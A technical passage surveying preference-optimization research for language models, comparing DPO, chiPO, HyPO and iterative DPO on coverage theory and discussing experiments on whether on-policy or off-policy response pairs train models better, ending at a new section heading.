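*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small change to the loss avoids DPO's coverage requirement, so the requirement can't simply be due to fixed pairs containing too little information. The new loss replaces DPO's log-ratio $\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $z+\log z$, and clips the resulting reward gap. The added $z$ grows much faster than $\log z$, so it strongly discourages the model from making a rare response common.

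The $\chi$PO method can learn a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The number of pairs it needs depends on $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$ for that one policy, while the number DPO needs depends on the largest value over all policies the model could represent.

An example with four responses shows the difference. Suppose there are $n=100$ pairs. The reference model writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It writes each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and one of these is worth 1 and the other 0. The remaining response is also worth 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case nothing in the data indicates which of the two is good. If the fitted reward happens to favour the wrong one, then at $\beta=0.1$ their formulas give the following policies:

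| Method | Safe response (worth 0.5) | Wrong rare response (worth 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% |
| DPO | 40% | 60% |
| $\chi$PO | 93% | 3% |

Both methods used the same pairs and had the same error in their reward estimates, but the error changed $\chi$PO's policy far less. A larger $\beta$ would also keep DPO's policy closer to the reference policy, but DPO would then learn less from the pairs. Huang and colleagues extend the example to show that neither changing $\beta$ nor adding an SFT term to DPO solves the problem. The need for global coverage therefore comes from DPO's loss, and offline training with a different loss can do without it.

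Theorists call this kind of caution pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for an offline method that uses its estimates directly, without pessimism, under a definition of coverage that applies to a pair of policies. How much coverage fixed data must have depends on the algorithm and the guarantee being proved.

### HyPO and unlabelled fresh samples

Song and colleagues took a different route and gave DPO the property that protects reinforcement learning. If a trainer could discard every policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$ before training, DPO would also need only local coverage. Nobody can list the policies of a language model, so they turned the limit into a constraint: minimise the DPO loss subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le 2R'/\beta$. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the constraint with a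 penalty:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

They call the method hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). The true value of $R'$ is unknown, so the trainer has to tune $\lambda$. At each step, the DPO term uses a batch of fixed pairs, and the penalty uses new responses from the current model, which need no labels. The gradient of the penalty is

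$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right],$$

so a step pushes down the samples whose probability has risen most. Suppose $y_3$ in the earlier example has a reference probability of one in a million, and the model has drifted to the alternative policy. About one sample in ten is then $y_3$, with a log-ratio of 11.5, compared with 0.37 for $y_1$. The penalty acts strongly on exactly the response that the DPO loss leaves free.

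For summarization, Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit posts with each method, using three random seeds. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in parentheses. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments on 600 posts.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
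| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO's divergence was clearly lower at both model sizes, and it was also lower when training continued for five epochs. The gain in win rate is convincing only for the larger model, because the smaller model's results varied by more than half the gain. HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's in comparable experiments, so controlling drift with fresh samples recovers only part of the online advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that reward models may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward, a difference their theory does not include.

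The chat experiments trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These runs are weaker evidence for the theory because HyPO also had a length penalty, which DPO lacked. Sampling also made HyPO slower to train, with one epoch taking 18 hours, compared with three for DPO on the same eight GPUs.

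*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the unlabelled samples differently, scoring each one with DPO's implicit reward, weighted by $\beta_1$, and subtracting a KL penalty weighted by $\beta_2$. Both are multiples of the same log-ratio, so their combined effect depends on $\beta_1-\beta_2$. If $\beta_2$ is larger, the term is a KL penalty like HyPO's, but if $\beta_1$ is larger, it reinforces responses that training has already made more likely. The paper reports better results than DPO and several online methods.

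Their preliminary experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data fits the coverage argument well. As offline DPO moved away from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate peaked and then fell. The win rate of GRPO with a learned reward did not fall over the range they tested. At low KL divergence, however, DPO had the higher win rate for the same divergence, so learning directly from the labels was an advantage when the policy stayed close to the data.

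### How each batch improves the next

HyPO never labels its fresh samples. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies what new labels add. In each round of its version of iterative DPO, the latest model generates $n$ pairs of responses, a labeller marks the preferred response in each, and training minimises the DPO loss on those pairs alone. The original model remains the reference throughout.

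Kim and colleagues study policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features for each response, and $\theta$ holds the weights that training adjusts. Comparing two responses gives information about a feature only if they differ in it. They therefore define coverage as the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance of the features under the target policy is at most $C$ times their variance under the sampling policy.

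Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy whose weights lie within distance $r$ of the target's. It equals 1 at the target and can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$. With high probability, one round of training from distance $r_k$ reaches a distance of at most $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $A$ collects the other constants and a logarithm. Kim and colleagues call the consequence the coverage improvement principle. A large enough batch brings the model closer to the target, a closer model writes more informative pairs, and the next round makes a smaller error with the same number of labels.

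For a numerical example, take $C(r)=e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and $A/n=0.005$:

| Round | Distance before training | Coverage of the pairs | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 17.1 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 1.2 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 1.2 | 0.076 |

Drawing all five batches from the starting model would leave a distance of about 0.64. Reaching 0.076 that way would take about 345 batches. Most of the improvement comes in the first three rounds, after which the batch size limits further improvement.

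### Sample needs at an error of 0.01

Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any offline method (one restricted to pairs from the starting model) needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to bring the weights within $\varepsilon$ of the target, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage. For iterative DPO, they emphasise a total on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ pairs. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000 and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 4.6, so the offline method needs about 2,200 times as many pairs, ignoring constant factors.

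That comparison omits part of the result. Even with perfect coverage, the number of labels needed to estimate the weights to within $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The full requirement for iterative DPO is the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the largest distance allowed between the starting weights and the target. The table uses $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ and ignores constants and hidden logarithms.

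| Starting coverage $C$ | Pairs from the starting model | Pairs with iterative DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 6.9 million | About 1,450 |

For a small enough $\varepsilon$, both requirements grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the saving approaches about $C/R^2$. The "exponential separation" that Kim and colleagues describe applies to the extra pairs needed because of poor coverage. Both methods also need roughly $C$ pairs before they learn anything useful, because a starting model that hardly ever writes informative responses gives iterative DPO little to learn from.

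The lower bound applies to pairs from any fixed source, with that source's coverage in place of the starting model's. If another model's responses cover the target better, a single dataset from that model could be more useful than one from the model being trained. The theorem is a reason for updating the sampler, but it gives no general reason to prefer a model's own responses.

Kim and colleagues also derive a schedule for batch sizes. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the best schedule has a large first batch to overcome poor coverage, smaller batches while coverage improves, and a large final batch for precision. The number of rounds then no longer depends on $\varepsilon$.

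### A designed sampler that needs two rounds

A model can take several rounds to reach good coverage because it samples some kinds of responses very rarely at first. Kim and colleagues propose supplying those responses deliberately. In both rounds of their hybrid method, half the pairs come from the current model and half from a fixed distribution that the trainer computes in advance.

The fixed distribution comes from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take. For each prompt, the algorithm looks for the mix of responses that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. It then uses a similar method to choose how often to use each prompt. For four responses with unrelated features, the best mix is uniform. A response that the model writes 0.5% of the time would then make up about 12.75% of the training samples.

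The designed half of the first round measures every feature, so the first update produces a policy with good coverage. In the second round, that policy's own samples provide precise information about the responses that matter under the target. Each round needs on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, however poor the starting model's coverage.

A trainer could prepare the designed half before training starts, so fixed data can be useful alongside fresh samples. But the calculation requires a known feature list and a separate design for every prompt, and each prompt has far too many possible responses to list. Kim and colleagues did not include the sampler in their language-model experiments.

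### Experiments with repeated sampling

The first experiment trained a Pythia model on the summarization task for five rounds, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs. The baseline trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round, which the starting model had also generated. The summaries improved steadily with new sampling, but the baseline levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch. The results are averages over five runs.

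The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. It also included preference distillation, which replaces each win-or-loss label with the win probability implied by the reward model's scores. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Training | DPO | Preference distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Offline, after 3 epochs | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| Fresh samples, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.9% |
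| Fresh samples, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| Fresh samples, round 3 | 45.4% | 44.0% |

New sampling gave DPO a final advantage of about 4 points. On the six capability tests, offline DPO led by 1.1 points on ARC and 1.6 on TruthfulQA, and the differences on the other four were under a point.

These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but they do not test its main prediction, which concerns the number of labelled pairs. In the summarization experiment, the model with fresh samples received five times as many labelled pairs as the baseline. A fair test would give the offline method the same total, all sampled from the starting model. In the chat experiment, the gains shrink from 7.9 to 3.3 to 2.3 points per round, as in the numerical example, but many training methods produce diminishing gains.

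The theory also predicts that replacing the reference model after every round is risky, because each round multiplies the policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ and the policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring response. REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward and uses the previous round's model as its reference, reached 43.8% in round 3 but fell to 42.9% by round 5. A corrected version kept improving, to 44.1%. The differences are small, but they support keeping the original reference model in long runs of iterative DPO.

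### How far the assumptions hold

Kim and colleagues' most important assumption is that each new label reflects the true preferences. Every round therefore adds new information. They note that with an imperfect labeller, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead. A reward model trained only on the original pairs adds no new information, so the theorem suits settings with new human labels or a strong outside judge. It cannot explain why online training performs better when both methods start from the same labels, as they did in the DeepMind experiments.

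A linear softmax policy is also much simpler than a language model, because its features never change and its DPO loss has a single minimum that standard methods can find. The proofs cover only where training ends, so they leave out squeezing and the other side effects of gradient steps. Song and colleagues do not need linear policies for their main theorems, but they too assume that training reaches a good fit, and that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for its reward model.

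Realizability is the assumption that some setting of the weights gives exactly the target policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that without it, DPO can lower the average reward even when the reference model covers every response equally. In their example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a single weight $\theta$ controls the policy, which is proportional to $(e^\theta,e^{-\theta},1)$. Raising the probability of the first response therefore always lowers that of the second, which is the best. If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO learns to raise the first. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities end near 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. More data of the same kind would not help. A language model has billions of weights, so its restrictions are much less severe.

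The required batch size is the hardest assumption to check. The version of the proof for ordinary distance requires $n$ to exceed $C$ by a factor of at least about $52e^{4\beta R}d/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest feature variance under the target and is at most of order $1/d$. With 100 features and $\beta R=1$, that factor is about 28 million, while the summarization dataset that Song and colleagues used has about 93,000 training pairs. Constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, so training may work with much smaller batches. But practitioners cannot use the theorem to determine whether a batch is large enough, and below the threshold it does not guarantee that the next round's coverage will improve.

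### Two meanings of coverage

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* uses "coverage" to mean the variety of responses in a dataset. Training on a shuffled archive of an online run usually failed to close the gap between online and offline algorithms, even though the archive has as much variety as the run itself. In the theorems, coverage relates a sampling distribution to the policies that training might produce. An archive can therefore contain varied responses and still omit nearly everything that some of those policies would write.

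The counterexample by Song and colleagues suggests why order could matter. When a model trains on a saved online run in its original order, each response is also a sample from the model's current weights. If the model starts to overproduce a bad response, that response soon appears in the data, and a comparison can lower its probability. If the data is shuffled, the model follows a different path and may drift towards responses that are missing from the data, whose probability the loss does not limit.

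The replay result is harder to explain with Kim and colleagues' account. In their linear setting, the order of the data makes no difference once training reaches the minimum of the loss, and the whole archive contains at least as much information as its last and best batch. Training on shuffled data should then work about as well as the original run. Labelling cannot explain the difference, because the labels came from an imperfect proxy in both cases. The more likely cause is that gradient training on a neural network does not extract all the information in the archive, and better coverage alone would not fix that.

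## Experiments in which the better source depended on the model

If the starting model seldom writes a good answer, another model's responses may be better than its own for the first round of training, and the coverage theorems do not rule this out. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared the two sources on several models. Some models learned more from their own responses and others from UltraFeedback's, and for one model the better source changed after the first round.

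### Two rounds in all four orders

The main experiment used three models that differed in their prior training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through SFT and RLHF. The model called Zephyr-7B was the SFT checkpoint from before Zephyr's DPO training. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no chat training, so the researchers first fine-tuned it for one epoch on UltraChat, the dialogue dataset used for Zephyr's SFT.

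All the pairs were responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The off-policy pairs came from the dataset itself. For the on-policy pairs, the model at the start of each round wrote two responses to each prompt. PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both sets, replacing GPT-4's labels on UltraFeedback. The comparison therefore avoids the change of labeller that complicates Guo and colleagues' results. Each round was one epoch of DPO, with the model at the start of the round as the reference model and $\beta=0.01$, which allows large changes from that reference.

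The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent, with the change from the previous checkpoint in parentheses.

| Round one | Round two | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| On-policy | – | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
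| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

In round one, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from off-policy ones, and on-policy pairs remained better from every starting checkpoint. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's responses as from its own. After that off-policy round, however, new samples from the improved Zephyr added 12.51 points, while UltraFeedback added only 3.00. Phi-2 did better with off-policy pairs each time, although neither source helped it much.

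The order of the rounds mattered most for Zephyr, which finished at 33.28% when the off-policy round came first and 22.22% when it came second. Sun and colleagues note that researchers rarely use on-policy pairs before off-policy pairs, because they usually sample new responses to correct the mismatch left by off-policy training. Llama-3 scored about 4 points higher with two on-policy rounds than with an off-policy round followed by an on-policy round.

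The results are reported without any spread across repeated runs. With 805 questions, the standard error is roughly 1.6 percentage points at a win rate of 30% and 0.8 at 5%. The main differences for Llama-3 and Zephyr are far larger than these errors, but those for Phi-2 are not. After an on-policy round, Phi-2's two options differed by only 0.18 points.

*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar split. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SFT but no preference training did significantly better when trained on pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, both already tuned to follow instructions, did better with their own pairs. The pattern for Llama-3 and for Mistral models at the SFT stage therefore does not depend on the particular responses in UltraFeedback.

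### Injection, then fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues explain their results by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection stage", the model rarely writes anything the labeller would rate highly. It learns little about good answers from comparing two of its own poor ones, so it needs diverse pairs from elsewhere. In the "preference fine-tuning stage", the model already writes fairly good answers and learns more from comparing high-quality responses. On this account, Llama-3 was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Zephyr reached it during the off-policy round, and Phi-2 never did.

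The results from the controlled problems with distant reward peaks may not apply to weak chat models. In those problems, partial credit let the models improve in small steps, but a weak chat model with two samples per prompt may have no small improvements to learn from.

UltraFeedback's responses differ from Zephyr's own in diversity, quality and source. To separate these properties, the researchers built a third dataset by sampling two responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelling them with PairRM. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, as UltraFeedback's are, but both responses in a pair come from the same model, as they do in Zephyr's own pairs.

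GPT-4 Turbo compared the quality of a random response from the Llama-3 pairs with that of the chosen response from UltraFeedback on 805 prompts. The Llama-3 response won 58.84% of the time after correction for length. Since it was always compared with UltraFeedback's chosen response, the Llama-3 data was clearly higher in quality.

Their measure of diversity within pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\pi(y_w^i\mid x^i)-\log\pi(y_l^i\mid x^i)\right],$$

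the average gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. They tracked it while training Zephyr and two Qwen models. The gap fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback pairs but stayed close to zero for the Llama-3 pairs, as it did for on-policy pairs. They concluded that the Llama-3 data were better in quality but less diverse, and trained Zephyr on each dataset.

| Pairs | Zephyr's gain in round one | Gain in round two, after an off-policy round |
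|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.65 | +3.00 |
| Sampled from Llama-3 | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| Zephyr's own | +5.58 | +12.51 |

In round one, the Llama-3 pairs were no more useful to Zephyr than its own, despite their high quality. In round two, they beat UltraFeedback by more than 5 points. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data cannot explain this reversal, because the Llama-3 pairs and UltraFeedback were both off-policy for Zephyr in both rounds. Zephyr scored 4 points higher with its own pairs than with the Llama-3 pairs in round two, but only after the length correction. The uncorrected win rates were almost identical, at 36.85% and 37.03%.

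The evidence that diversity mattered is weaker. Two completely different responses have a gap of zero if the model assigns them equal probability, and gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average. The measure is also closely related to the gap that DPO is designed to widen, so a large movement during training may show only that the model could easily tell the two responses apart. UltraFeedback pairs usually contain responses from two models of different strength, whereas two samples from Llama-3 tend to be alike. Contrast within each pair would explain the round-one result as well as diversity does, and it would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs can train a model badly.

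*InCo-DPO* casts further doubt on the diversity explanation. Its off-policy pairs all came from one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, yet they beat the Mistral model's own pairs, which the paper attributes to their higher reward. Zephyr is also a Mistral model that had been through SFT on UltraChat, but it gained nothing extra from high-quality Llama-3 pairs. The difference may come from how the two papers formed pairs. *InCo-DPO* selected the highest- and lowest-reward responses from five of the Mistral model's own samples and built its Qwen pairs similarly, while Sun and colleagues labelled just two samples. Selecting the extremes increases the contrast within a pair without adding another source model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is also much stronger than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so its responses may have been good enough to help where Llama-3's did not.

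Zephyr's round-two result may partly reflect repeated data. Sun and colleagues describe only one UltraFeedback dataset, so the second off-policy round appears to have reused pairs that Zephyr had already trained on, while the Llama-3 pairs and the new samples were unfamiliar. In round two, UltraFeedback added 8.52 points when Zephyr's first round had been on-policy, but only 3.00 when Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback. Some of the apparent change of stage could therefore have occurred because the data helped less the second time. Using a different half of UltraFeedback in each round would test this. Repetition cannot explain why one source worked better for Llama-3, because that difference was already present in round one.

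### The boundary measurement algorithm

Sun and colleagues propose a test that a trainer can run before each round to find the model's stage. It requires no training, only samples and a labeller:

1. Take a set of prompts for which off-policy pairs exist.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the labeller compare each of these with each of the two off-policy responses, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
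4. Count the comparisons won by the model's responses ($V_{\mathrm{on}}$) and by the off-policy responses ($V_{\mathrm{off}}$).
5. If $V_{\mathrm{off}}$ is larger, the model is in the injection stage and should train on the off-policy pairs. Otherwise, it is in the fine-tuning stage and should train on its own.

The boundary score is $V_{\mathrm{on}}/(V_{\mathrm{on}}+V_{\mathrm{off}})$, and a score of 0.5 divides the stages. A caption in the paper puts $V_{\mathrm{off}}$ in the numerator, which would reverse the stages and contradict the algorithm. The researchers used 2,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts and estimated that the calculation takes 3.2% as much compute as one epoch of DPO.

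In this invented example, a labeller's preferences follow hidden scores from 1 to 10. The table shows three prompts before and after a round of off-policy training.

| Prompt | Scores of the off-policy pair | Model's scores before | Wins before | Model's scores after | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how tides work | 5 and 8 | 4 and 6 | 1 of 4 | 6 and 7 | 2 of 4 |
| Write a thank-you note | 5 and 4 | 7 and 3 | 2 of 4 | 7 and 6 | 4 of 4 |
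| Plan a week of meals | 6 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 1 of 4 | 7 and 3 | 2 of 4 |

The model wins 4 of 12 comparisons before training, for a boundary score of 0.33, so the algorithm recommends off-policy pairs. After training it wins 8 of 12, which raises the score to 0.67 and changes the recommendation to on-policy pairs. If the model's two thank-you notes after training were nearly identical, the count for those notes would still be 4 of 4. The injection stage is supposed to favour diverse data, but the test for that stage does not measure diversity.

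### From matching distributions to counting wins

The theory behind the algorithm concerns an ideal distribution over responses, $\pi_G$, defined by

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big),$$

where $p^*$ gives the labeller's preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this makes $\pi_G(y\mid x)$ proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so a response with a higher reward is always more probable. Sun and colleagues argue that the best training responses come from whichever source is closer to $\pi_G$.

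Nobody can calculate that distance for real text, so the paper uses "preference consistency" instead. A distribution's consistency is the share of response pairs for which it gives the labeller's preferred response the higher probability. This substitute is looser than the paper implies, because two distributions can rank every response identically and still differ greatly. For example, probabilities of 60% and 40% give the same ranking as 90% and 10%.

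A second simplification removes the probabilities. The researchers assume that the current model always assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the off-policy ones, and that the off-policy source does the reverse. Each one's ranking then matches the labeller's exactly when its own response wins, so the two consistencies can be compared by counting wins.

In a check on nine checkpoints, the model's own response was more likely in 84% to 97% of comparisons. The assumption could not be checked for the off-policy source, because UltraFeedback's responses came from many models and have no single distribution to query. But in practice the algorithm doesn't use either source's probabilities, only the labeller's head-to-head preference between the two sets of responses.

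### Fourteen correct choices out of fifteen

The researchers calculated the score for each model in the main experiment and for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which they had also fine-tuned on UltraChat. Each cell in the table shows the score at a checkpoint and, in parentheses, the source that produced the better length-controlled win rate in the next round.

| Model | At the start | After an off-policy round | After an on-policy round |
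|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 (on-policy) | 0.66 (on-policy) | 0.69 (on-policy) |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 (off-policy) | 0.66 (on-policy) | 0.58 (off-policy) |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 (off-policy) | 0.25 (off-policy) | 0.23 (off-policy) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 (off-policy) | 0.47 (off-policy) | 0.38 (off-policy) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 (off-policy) | 0.26 (off-policy) | 0.24 (off-policy) |

A trainer who followed the score would have chosen the better source in 14 of the 15 cases. However, using on-policy pairs for Llama-3 and off-policy pairs for every other model would also have been right in 14 cases, without any measurement. Zephyr was the only model whose score crossed 0.5, so the evidence that the score can detect a change of stage within a model comes from Zephyr alone, and there the score was right in two of three cases.

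The wrong prediction was for Zephyr after an on-policy round. The score of 0.58 predicted that more on-policy pairs would work better, but UltraFeedback added 8.52 points and new samples only 5.46. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the poorer quality of Zephyr's own responses, which had a length-controlled win rate of 46% against UltraFeedback's. That figure comes from a different test, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge instead of PairRM and only UltraFeedback's chosen responses as opponents. The result can therefore change with the judge and the opponents, which is a problem for any boundary fixed at 0.5. The GPT-4 Turbo test also rated the Llama-3 pairs above UltraFeedback, although they trained Zephyr far less well than UltraFeedback did in round one.

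Several of the correct choices are weak evidence. Pythia's win rate never exceeded 3%, and both sources lowered it in round one. The differences between its options, 0.26 to 0.58 points, amount to two to five of the 805 questions. Pythia scored low despite being nearly as large as Zephyr, so a model's size alone does not determine how its responses compare with the dataset's.

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are clearer support. In round one, off-policy pairs raised its length-corrected win rate from 5.41% to 7.24%, while on-policy pairs lowered it to 4.85%. After the off-policy round, the score had risen to 0.47. From there, a second off-policy round raised the win rate to 9.27%, and an on-policy round raised it to 7.65%. Without the length correction, the on-policy round did better, at 11.12% compared with 10.06%, so the better source near the boundary depended on the metric. Qwen also gained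 about 2 points from each off-policy round, which shows that repeated pairs do not always lose their value as quickly as they did for Zephyr.

### A collapse with another loss

The researchers repeated the main experiment with SLiC-HF, a method that penalises a pair until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin, and found broadly the same pattern. In round one, Llama-3 gained more from on-policy pairs, while Zephyr and Phi-2 gained more from off-policy pairs. After an off-policy round, Zephyr again switched to gaining more from on-policy pairs. After an on-policy round, where Zephyr's score was 0.60, the two sources gave it nearly the same result (19.84% and 19.93%).

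In the exception, Llama-3 trained with SLiC-HF had a win rate of 28.88% after an off-policy round, and its score of 0.66 indicated that on-policy pairs would work better next. Training on them cut the win rate to 12.66%, about half of what it had been before any of this training. A second off-policy round instead left it almost unchanged, at 28.18%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the drop was due to the difference between SLiC-HF and DPO, since DPO gained 12.84 points at the same step, but they do not identify a mechanism. Comparing the quality of the two sets of responses could not have revealed the cause, because the score does not depend on the loss, the learning rate or how far the weights will move.

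### What a stage adds to a quality comparison

Much of the evidence fits a simpler rule than the two-stage account, which is that training on the dataset works better while the model's own responses are still worse than the dataset's. Sun and colleagues accept that the boundary between stages is relative. The same model can be in either stage, depending on the off-policy pairs and the labeller. Zephyr's stage therefore depends on how its responses compare with UltraFeedback's according to PairRM, and stronger off-policy responses would move the boundary.

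The simpler statement does not explain the results with the Llama-3 pairs, though. When PairRM compared each model's responses with UltraFeedback's, Llama-3's starting score was 0.62 and Zephyr's was only 0.40. If quality were all that mattered in round one, the Llama-3 pairs should have trained Zephyr best. They did no better than Zephyr's own pairs and fell more than 7 points short of UltraFeedback's. Tang and colleagues similarly found that pairs of excellent responses barely improved a weak model. Something besides quality therefore matters early in training, but the boundary score does not measure it and the experiment does not establish that it is diversity.

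Answer length may partly explain Zephyr's result. Its answers averaged 824 characters before training, 1,278 after a round on its own pairs and 1,903 after a round on UltraFeedback. Even after the correction for length, a fuller answer may score better because it contains more useful content. Zephyr rarely wrote such answers at first, so it could not learn much about them from pairs of its own responses.

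PairRM supplied every training label and every boundary score. The score may agree with the training results partly because both relied on PairRM, although GPT-4 Turbo judged the final answers. A different labeller could move the boundary in either direction. All the scores used one off-policy dataset, UltraFeedback, whose responses date from 2023. Most current chat models would probably beat those responses easily, and the algorithm would then always recommend on-policy pairs. No model in the experiments had more than 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2.0 was the only benchmark, so these results concern general chat. Li and Khashabi found that the better source can differ between tasks for the same model.

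### Off-policy pairs first at 70 billion parameters

A recent recipe shows that an off-policy round can still be useful for a large model late in its training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes two open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both went through SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before preference training. The developers used only online DPO for preference training of the smaller model. For the larger one, they ran offline DPO on other models' responses before online DPO, because online DPO alone led to short, brittle answers.

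Reinforcement learning reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's average response from 367 tokens to 253. The developers then compared offline and online DPO starting from that checkpoint. Each offline pair consisted of the best and worst responses to a prompt from a pool of 24 models.

| Measure | Before DPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all benchmarks | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
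| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 231 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |

Offline DPO's lead came mostly from chat, where it gained 20 points while doubling response length. Online DPO was better on knowledge and instruction following and produced far fewer degenerate outputs. The final recipe used an offline round to restore length, followed by an online round. Chat scores rose by 25.9 points over the two rounds, and degenerate outputs fell to 3.3%.

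This is hard to call an early stage of training, since the model had already been through SFT and reinforcement learning. Its own samples specifically lacked longer answers, which other models could supply. A smaller model from the same family did not need other models' samples for this, which also counts against treating the boundary as a level of capability.

The comparison does not isolate the source of the pairs, because the offline and online runs used different judges and different versions of the DPO loss. The online run also used a learning rate tuned on the smaller model. At the same settings, the responses of an earlier 70-billion-parameter Apertus model had shrunk from 280 tokens to 160, while a lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ kept them near 250. The training settings may therefore have caused some of the need for an off-policy round. *Apertus 1.5* reports no run with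 the rounds in the opposite order, so the gain from putting the off-policy round first is unmeasured at this size.

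## Changing who wrote the responses in multilingual, safety and general training

The Apertus runs could not isolate the effect of who wrote the responses. A cleaner test changes only the model that writes them (the generator) and keeps the prompts, labeller and training settings fixed. Studies of multilingual and safety training come close to this design, and they found better results with a model's own responses. In general post-training, however, pairs written entirely by other models have produced some of the largest gains recorded for DPO.

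### A multilingual swap with a smaller model

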